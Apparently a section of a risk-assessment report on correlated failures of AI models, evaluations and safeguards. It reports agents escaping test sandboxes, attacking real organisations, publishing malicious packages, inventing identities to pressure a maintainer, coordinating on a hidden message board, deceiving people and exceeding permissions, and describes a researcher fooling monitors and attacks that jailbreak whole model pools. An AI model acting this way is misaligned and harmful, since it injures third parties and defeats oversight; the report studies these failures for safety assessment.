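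The same check is needed for *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, in which all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 50 items across three tests. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item per test. The paper notes that difficult items could also cause this. Some of the human answers may also be wrong.

Some correlation between models' errors remains after an audit of the reference answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions requiring rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Errors were not noticeably more correlated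 between models from the same family than between other models.

### Forecasts and simulated trades

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro excluded the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models seemed likely to have read about during training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

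That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. For example, two forecasters might know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen. Each says 50%, plus or minus a random amount that is typically 20 points, and their random amounts are unrelated. Both forecasts tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86, higher than that of any pair in Spiro's study, although the forecasts are uncorrelated.

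Spiro's comparison of the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, would be fair only if both groups answered the same questions and error was defined the same way. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro's evidence of a common bias is more convincing. All three models overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

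Ross and colleagues, whose variance formula appeared earlier, measured trading decisions instead. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They averaged five responses per scenario and removed the part of each model's trades that followed the price gap. They then correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

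Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Capability and company together explained 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the capability test. The leftover part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across more models could remove only about half of that, leaving at least 0.010. Even a very large group of such models would therefore be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

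The result about companies rests on very little data. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed with so few pairs, and Kim and colleagues did find one on both of their much larger leaderboards. The leftover part of a trade is also not necessarily a mistake, because trades will be correlated if several models react sensibly to the same price trend.

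### Counting the attacks that break a pool of models

A fixed list of questions measures failures that nobody is trying to cause. An attacker searches for inputs that work, and gains most from an input that works on many models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore propose a measure called *systemic adversarial robustness*, or SAR. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool:

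SAR = k / M

Here *M* is the number of models, and *k* is the smallest number of attacks that together compromise at least a fraction 1 − δ of them. An attack is a single altered input, and a model is compromised if any of the attacks makes it give an unsafe response. If one attack breaks all ten models in a pool, SAR for the whole pool is 0.1. If every model needs its own attack, SAR is 1. Tests of individual models could give identical results for these two pools, since every model in both can be broken.

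Nobody can check every possible input, so the researchers use a greedy search. It looks for the attack that breaks the most models, sets those models aside, and repeats on the rest until it has broken the chosen share of models. The result is an upper bound on the number of attacks needed, because a better search might find a smaller set. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that the models share a weakness, but a high one may only mean that the search was poor.

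The researchers applied this to pools of open models before and after distillation, first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in the pool.

| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
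| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Distillation may also have made each model easier to break on its own, which would reduce the number of attacks even without a new common weakness. As ten small models in a third pool were distilled on DeepSeek-R1, their average individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%. This suggests that the models became vulnerable to more of the same attacks, although the two percentages are on different scales. Giving each model in a comparison pool a different teacher would be a cleaner test.

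As designed, the search needs detailed access to every model in the pool, and frontier developers do not have that access to their rivals' models. A government testing institute with access to several companies' models could run the search and publish only the number of attacks.

### From test errors to catastrophes

Exam errors mainly reflect what models don't know or can't work out, while misalignment concerns what they try to do, so a correlation in exam errors doesn't necessarily mean a correlation in misalignment. Even on ordinary tasks, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 for true-or-false claims to 0.65 for rough estimates, so there is no good reason to apply any one of these values to catastrophic failures. Models can also behave very differently from each other, as they did in Vaid's experiments on copied cheating.

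Correlation matters much more when failures are rare. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, errors were common, and correlation accounted for only about half of the cases in which two models were wrong together. Suppose instead that two models each have a 1% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both models fail is 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.36, the study's within-family figure, the chance is 0.37%, nearly all of it due to the correlation. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 by choosing models from different families would lower the joint risk by 27%, a much larger benefit than the study found for ordinary errors. But nobody knows whether these correlations apply to serious failures.

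High accuracy on common cases is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when a rare group is missing from data that several models share. Its example is a group of qualified applicants whom every lender or employer then rejects, but the arithmetic also applies to an unusual kind of dangerous request. Suppose one in a thousand requests is of this kind, and five developers train their filters on the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include none of these requests, in which case all five filters could miss them and still be right 99.9% of the time. If each developer collected its own 1,000 examples, the chance that all five sets lacked them would be 0.7%. Developers could reduce the risk by the same amount by pooling their data into a shared set of 5,000 examples.

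The models in these studies are mostly well behind the frontier. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and most of the models in the trading study were small, cheap versions. If correlation keeps rising with capability, it could be higher among today's leading models. Joint errors could still become rarer if each model makes fewer errors. For example, if each model's error rate falls from 20% to 2% while the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of questions that both get wrong falls from 8.8% to 1.2%. But when one model is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong rises from 44% to 61%, so the second model is a worse check on the first even though both have improved. Fewer exam errors also do not make a model safer in every respect, since a model that knows more biology may be more help to an attacker.

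Correlation can also change abruptly under stress. Ross and colleagues tested three models in simulated markets where all the AI traders used the same model. With ordinary market commentary, every trade the models made pushed the price towards the asset's true value. The researchers then gave all the traders the same false commentary, which claimed the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared. The share of trades in the right direction fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. When AI models did all the trading, prices ended five to seven times further from the true value than when traders acted at random. Observations made under ordinary commentary would not have revealed the problem, because there were no wrong-way trades to compare.

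### What an assessor can conclude

The evidence is strong enough to reject independent failure as a default assumption. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the fact that a second model comes from a different company is weak evidence that it will catch the first one's errors. An assessor who multiplies two developers' failure probabilities together should have to justify doing so.

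The evidence is too weak to estimate a correlation for catastrophic failures. An assessor could instead report the risk that both developers fail under several assumed correlations. If each developer has a 1% risk, the joint risk is 0.01% with no correlation, 0.11% with a correlation of 0.1, and 0.31% with a correlation of 0.3. The assessment should state that the choice of range is a judgement.

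Developers and outside evaluators could get more relevant measurements by running the same tests for blackmail, sabotage or cheating on models from several companies and publishing the result of every scenario, not only the averages. Anyone could then calculate how often the models misbehave in the same scenarios. Kim and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis needs no new data when models have already answered the same questions. Goel and colleagues also ask for question-level results.

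*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates from outputs alone how similarly two models produce text. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, this similarity helped predict which models would fail together, even after the researchers controlled for capability and similarity of meaning. An assessor who has no answer key could use it to decide which pairs of models to examine first.

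A high correlation between models' failures should change an estimate of industry-wide risk more than a low one. If models from several companies sabotage the same simulated task, the assessor should raise the estimate. A low correlation on exams is a much weaker reason to lower it, because exams are unlikely to reveal a backdoor planted in all of those models.

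## Finding the blind spots that evaluations share

Tests can share errors just as models can, as in the earlier example of five developers using the same flawed biology exam. Assessors usually respond to an uncertain result by running more tests, which doesn't help when the tests share an error.

### Twenty tests worth about four

Suppose an assessor runs several tests on one model, each giving a risk score from 0 to 100. A simple description of result *i* is

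yᵢ = θ + b + εᵢ

where *θ* is the true risk, *b* is a bias common to all tests that use the method, and *εᵢ* is noise that affects only test *i*, such as luck in the choice of questions. The assessor sees only *yᵢ*.

Let the noise have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points. The assessor thinks the bias could go either way, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error of a single test then has a variance of 10² + 5² = 125. Averaging 20 tests divides the noise by 20 but leaves the bias alone:

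Var(average error) = 5² + 10²/20 = 30

That is a typical error of 5.5 points. The effective number of tests is about four (125/30 ≈ 4.2). A thousand tests would reduce the typical error only to 5.0 points, and the effective number cannot exceed five.

An assessor can't detect the problem from the scores alone, because all 20 contain the same bias and differ only because of the noise. If the assessor calculates the margin of error from the spread of the scores, the result is 10/√20, or 2.2 points, less than half the real figure.

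A second method helps much more. With ten tests from each of two methods whose biases are unrelated, the variance is 5²/2 + 10²/20 = 17.5. The typical error is therefore 4.2 points, which is lower than any number of tests from a single method could achieve.

The bias matters less when an assessor compares two models, because it cancels out if it is the same for both. Five developers could therefore use one test to rank their models correctly and still all misjudge how dangerous the models are. But the bias may differ between models, for instance if a more capable one recognises tests more easily. The direction of the bias may also be known, and an assessor who thinks a method understates risk by, say, 5 points on average should add 5 points to the estimate as well as widening the range. Measuring the real bias of a test for catastrophic risk, though, would require knowing the true risk.

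### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In summer 2026, several organisations discovered that they had all been too confident that their tests were isolated. Developers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in released products. They then rely heavily on the test environment to keep the model away from real systems.

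On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from such an environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's solutions. The environment gave them no direct internet access, so they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the test itself. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents, which were supposed to work separately, had improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were.

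Anthropic started searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents by the next day. All three occurred in the misconfigured tests mentioned earlier, which gave Claude internet access by mistake. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built those tests.

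In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

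Other Irregular customers had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target, as OpenAI (2026) reported in August. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside organisation, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes that breach to Irregular's misconfiguration too.

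The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered a different case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge by seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations across ten of the runs. In the most serious attempt, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

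| | OpenAI's own test | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models broke out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Developers of the models involved | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| How the problem came to light | Security alerts at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Anthropic's search of old records | Security alert at AISI |
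| Time before discovery | Early signs in late May, alert on 19 July | About seven months for the earliest known case | Three days |

In all three settings, the testers had removed the usual filters and had no monitoring that could stop a run in time. The agents had also met tasks that they could not solve within the rules, or thought they could not. This only partly explains what happened at AISI, where some agents misbehaved despite having correct instructions.

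The technical faults were different, and a flaw in OpenAI's package software gave Anthropic no information about Irregular's network settings. But both companies had assumed that their test environments were isolated, and OpenAI's disclosure showed that this assumption could be false. Anthropic was right to treat a rival's incident as evidence about itself. An assessor who had only checked Anthropic for the same software flaw would have found nothing.

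The order of events reflects less well on Anthropic's own monitoring. US congressman Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. A count from such a search should therefore be reported as a minimum.

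### Counting related incidents

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that its customers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, not materially separate incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, University of Surrey computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a common root cause are still separate.

The right count depends on what the assessor wants to estimate. The customers' reports may describe only one case of a contractor misconfiguring a test, but they include several cases of models attacking real systems. To calculate how often models attack real systems, an assessor also needs the number of runs in which they could have done so. Irregular gives only an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and no total count of incidents.

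Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who checked 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. At AISI, the rate was 10 in 122, or 8%. A rate measured in one test environment is a poor guide to the rate in another.

AISI's runs were not independent of each other either. One agent left public messages with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Mythos 5 went outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, but some runs influenced others, so these figures can't be read as separate failure rates for the two models.

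### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can bias many behaviour tests at once. The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test, which would make every developer's results understate the risk. This bias would probably grow as models became better at recognising tests.

The summer incidents complicate this, because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. A model that believes it is being tested may behave worse if it concludes that its actions can't cause harm. An assessor therefore can't assume the direction of the bias.

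In July, Anthropic largely accepted Mythos 5's statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised this view in September, after restarting the model from various points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they saw individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on.

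The internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, and in July Anthropic counted this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted the run in the same experiments, the model usually continued the attack. Its original decision to stop may have been luck, so it was weak evidence that newer models are safer.

Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This result could come from a model that would have held back in reality or from one that uses the idea of a simulation as an excuse, and more runs would not distinguish between the two. Other developers face the same difficulty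 if they test dangerous behaviour in simulations.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this serious. None included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

### Saturated benchmarks and a survey of 16 staff

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer measures improvement. If two models score 98% and 99%, one could still be far more capable than the other. Saturation affects all developers that use the benchmark at about the same time, and it makes rules that rely on similar scores, such as the EU Code's "similarly safe" provision, less dependable.

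When an evaluation is saturated, an assessor can safely treat a near-perfect score as a warning that the model may have the ability being tested. An assessor who still wants to rule out that ability has a harder task, because doing so requires other evidence.

Anthropic was in this position in February 2026. Models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous research, so its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR criticised the survey for faults that could have affected all the respondents in the same way.

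The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic also told employees that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher capability level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five employees whose answers initially implied more risk to clarify them, but did not contact those who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one had never answered that question directly.

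METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and more precise answers, such as a chance below 1%. A larger sample would reduce only the noise in the equation above, while the other two changes would reduce the bias. METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions well, because its earlier research had found that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their work. If METR is right, surveys at other companies would have the same weakness even with perfect wording.

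Another objection was to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Models could still speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments while people chose the direction, and a test for full automation would not detect this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. This evidence was useful because it did not depend on the opinions of Anthropic's staff, but the evidence from public use came too late to inform the release decision.

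### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more time or clearer instructions. A test with weak elicitation underestimates the model's abilities.

The OpenAI incident showed one way this can happen. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they used the message board to share discoveries and combine their computing power. OpenAI thinks this may have let them achieve much more than any one agent could have. The agents mainly responsible were also using an exceptionally large amount of computation to reason. If several developers test only single agents with modest amounts of computation, they could all underestimate what an attacker could do with a large group of agents.

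Evaluations can also overstate an agent's skill if they count runs in which it cheated. METR found cheating in some apparently successful runs on difficult software tasks, so testers need to read the records of successes as well as failures.

Efforts to make tests safer could give them a new shared bias. AISI is tightening its control of internet access, OpenAI plans to develop shared practices with other laboratories and evaluators, and Irregular is writing a paper on best practice. These are sensible responses to the summer's incidents, but Irregular also argues that tests without internet access can be unrealistic, since real attackers use it. If every evaluator adopts the same restrictions, they could all underestimate models' hacking ability by a similar amount. They could reduce this risk by giving models a realistic imitation of the internet and occasionally comparing the results with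 those of closely supervised tests that allow real access.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The Irregular case shows the danger of relying on the same few evaluators. But an evaluator that works with several developers can see patterns that none of them could see alone. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR announced that it aimed to assess the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry.

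METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers February and March of that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

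For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed the agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own systems) and information from the companies. To judge what agents might try to do, it collected incidents from public documents, confidential company reports and its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It also studied the companies' monitoring. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

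METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

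The summer incidents fit this pattern, since the agents broke rules while pursuing tasks people had given them. They also show why "active investigation" matters. At OpenAI, one team had noticed some of the agents' activity in May, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board. The agents had rebuilt it by 8 July.

Examining the four companies together let METR compare confidential incidents from several developers, which a single company could not do, and so treat overreach on hard tasks as a general pattern rather than one model's quirk. METR also established that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitoring their written reasoning was likely to work at all four. Each company could confirm this for its own model but would not normally know its rivals' designs.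 METR adds that the project's breadth let it state limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

The arrangement also has weaknesses. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR made public, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions. This is better than METR's review of the February survey, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. Still, a company could withhold its most embarrassing evidence, making it hard for readers to tell whether a general conclusion applied equally to all four companies. The hands-on test of monitoring was done only at Anthropic, so it provides much less information about the other three.

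METR's methods are now a common factor as well. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the OpenAI incident. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents and is discussing a review of AISI's. A weakness in how METR interprets transcripts could therefore affect the conclusions about all three organisations' incidents. Giving one of these investigations to a team that has never used METR's tools would partly guard against this.

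### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies made a similar error before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks combined thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch judged how safe these securities were. Many received the highest rating, triple-A, often from more than one agency.

The second rating added less information than investors thought. The agencies used similar models and relied on data from a period when American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide. When they did, loans in different regions defaulted together, and it emerged that the agencies had misjudged many of the same securities. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

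In the equation above, *b* corresponds to the agencies' shared assumption about house prices, and their agreement did nothing to reduce it. The banks that sold the securities also chose and paid the agencies, so an agency with stricter standards risked losing business. The banks also knew enough about the agencies' models to design securities that would barely earn the desired rating. An AI developer could similarly choose a lenient evaluator, or train its model to pass a familiar test without making it safer.

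The comparison has limits. METR, for example, receives access and computing credits from companies it assesses, which is a possible source of pressure but does not show that its conclusions are biased. The agencies' mistakes also became obvious within a few years, as borrowers stopped paying. AI assessors can't wait for a series of catastrophes to reveal which tests were wrong, so they need other ways to look for common biases.

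### Ways to look for a common bias

An assessor can begin by using methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. Anthropic changed its view of the Mythos 5 incident after supplementing the model's written reasoning with restarted runs and measurements of the model's internal activity. Two simulations from different companies would be less useful together, because a model might recognise both as tests. Before counting two methods as separate, the assessor should list what would make each give a falsely reassuring result and check whether the lists overlap.

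Developers can measure how much testers miss by planting flaws in a model. Suppose a developer prepares copies of a model with 20 known flaws, such as hidden triggers, and three teams each find 12 of them. If the teams' misses were unrelated, about one flaw would escape all three (20 × 0.4³ = 1.3). If the same eight escape every team, the teams share a blind spot, and those eight flaws show where it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar test of monitors. METR gave agents an additional task alongside their main one and measured how often a second model noticed.

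This method is limited because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Known incidents can serve the same purpose, with the same limitation. When Anthropic extended its search to 481 million transcripts, the search found all four known incidents again. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The search may also be better at finding incidents like those its designers already knew about than at finding other kinds.

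Hiring a second evaluator helps only if that evaluator works differently. Two firms may use the same public benchmark, the same software for running agents or the same contractor. Developers should ask evaluators to disclose these dependencies, and regulators could compare the lists across the industry. With such lists, every other customer would have known immediately after the Irregular incidents that it needed to search its records.

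Developers can also exchange tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Suppose developer A's model has a risk score of 10 on A's tests and 18 on B's, while B's model scores 17 on A's tests and 9 on B's. Each model looks 8 points safer on its own developer's tests, perhaps because the developer trained it on similar problems. Without the exchange, the companies would have published 10 and 9. The averages over both tests are 14 and 13, which are probably closer to the truth. But if both sets of tests understate the risk by another 5 points, the exchange will not reveal it, because all four scores will be too low by the same amount. To detect that error, the companies would need a test from someone who does not share their assumptions.

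## Checking whether safeguards fail for the same reason

Developers usually put several safeguards between a dangerous request and a harmful result. They train the model to refuse, add a filter that screens requests and answers, and run a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards. If one cause can defeat all of these, they protect much less than they would if they failed independently.

### Why assessors multiply

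Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor also misses 1%. If their failures are independent, the chance that a dangerous request gets past both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Assessors may be tempted to multiply the two rates because this takes far fewer trials than measuring the joint rate directly. They can estimate each 1% from a few thousand trials, but would need about 30,000 trials without a single joint failure to show that the joint rate is below 0.01%.

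The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(monitor fails | filter fails)

Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of harmful requests on average. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01% chance that both miss a request, but this is right only if the monitor also misses 1% of the requests that get past the filter. Many of those requests got through because someone disguised them well, so the monitor may miss more of them. If it misses 20%, the chance that both fail is 0.2%, which is 20 times as high.

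The assumption that safeguards fail independently is harder to test when failures are rarer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independent failure at the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to replace an experiment.

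### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A power plant may have two emergency generators in case one fails, but a maintenance crew that follows a faulty procedure can disable both. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure by a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. In this example, the cause is the faulty procedure, and the coupling mechanism is that one crew services both generators. The paper adapts the beta factor, an older method for hardware, to the software in nuclear control systems.

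The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backup. If *Q* is the component's total chance of failure, β*Q* is the common part and (1 − β)*Q* is its own. Both components fail if the common cause strikes or if each fails separately:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If a filter and a monitor each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1), both fail together about 0.11% of the time. Shared causes account for 0.1% and coinciding independent failures for 0.008%. The total is about eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

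Nearly all of the 0.108% joint chance of failure comes from the first term, so adding a third safeguard exposed to the same common cause would lower it only to 0.100%. Halving β would lower it much more, to 0.059% with just two safeguards. If failures were independent, the joint chance for three safeguards would be 0.0001%.

### Estimating beta from failure records

American nuclear engineers estimate these shares from a national database of equipment failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the current method, which counts failure events rather than failed components:

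αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here *m* is the number of components in a group and *nₖ* is the number of events in which exactly *k* of them failed. Suppose the records for pairs of pumps contain 98 events in which only one pump failed and 2 in which both did. Then α₂ is 2%. These events include 102 pump failures, 4 of them in events where both failed, so β is 4/102, or about 3.9%.

The share depends heavily on the cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.07% overall, but 1.52% for design faults, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures. An engineer who knows why one pump failed can therefore make a better estimate for the next one.

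Even this industry has less and less data, because its equipment has become more reliable. The database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make. Where engineers have no records, they can use the international standard IEC 61508 to convert answers to a checklist about separation, diversity and maintenance into a value of β.

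AI developers have neither such records nor a checklist tested against real failures. The nuclear estimates use 15 years of data on equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its model and filters several times a year. Developers also have no common definition of a failed safeguard and no shared database. Any β for AI safeguards, including the 0.1 used here, is therefore an assumption.

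Engineers use β only for the common causes that they can't list individually. If one digital control system can disable several pumps, Ma and colleagues say the assessor should model that link explicitly. Likewise, if a filter and a monitor run on the same server, the server's failure should have its own line in the calculation.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed protecting software the way engineers protect hardware, through redundancy. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. This method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

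Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version passed a required 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

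The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Working far apart did not prevent shared faults, since every one found in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. In one case, a program can detect that three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

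### Varying difficulty as an explanation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together without any contact between their authors. They let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programs come from programmers picked at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, it is

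P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. When difficulty varies, multiplying the average failure rates gives too low a figure, as it did for the exam with an easy half and a hard half. If one input in a hundred makes half of all programs fail and the other inputs make none fail, the average failure rate is 0.5% and the joint rate is 0.25%, a hundred times what multiplication gives.

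The formula assumes that both programs are written by programmers from the same population. Littlewood and Miller later allowed for different development methods, replacing the variance with a covariance that measures whether the same inputs tend to cause failures under both methods. If one method does badly where the other does well, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if failures were independent. A developer choosing a second safeguard should therefore look for one that works well on the cases where the first is likely to fail.

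### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise, with no required development standards and too little testing before acceptance. Their own later study had found few identical faults, which they took as evidence that disciplined teams could achieve independence.

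Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that their programs had an average failure rate of only 0.07%, lower than any rate published in the critics' studies. They also point out that the critics counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults can miss many coincident failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports on a NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities, reached the same conclusion about independence, and one of the critics took part in that project.

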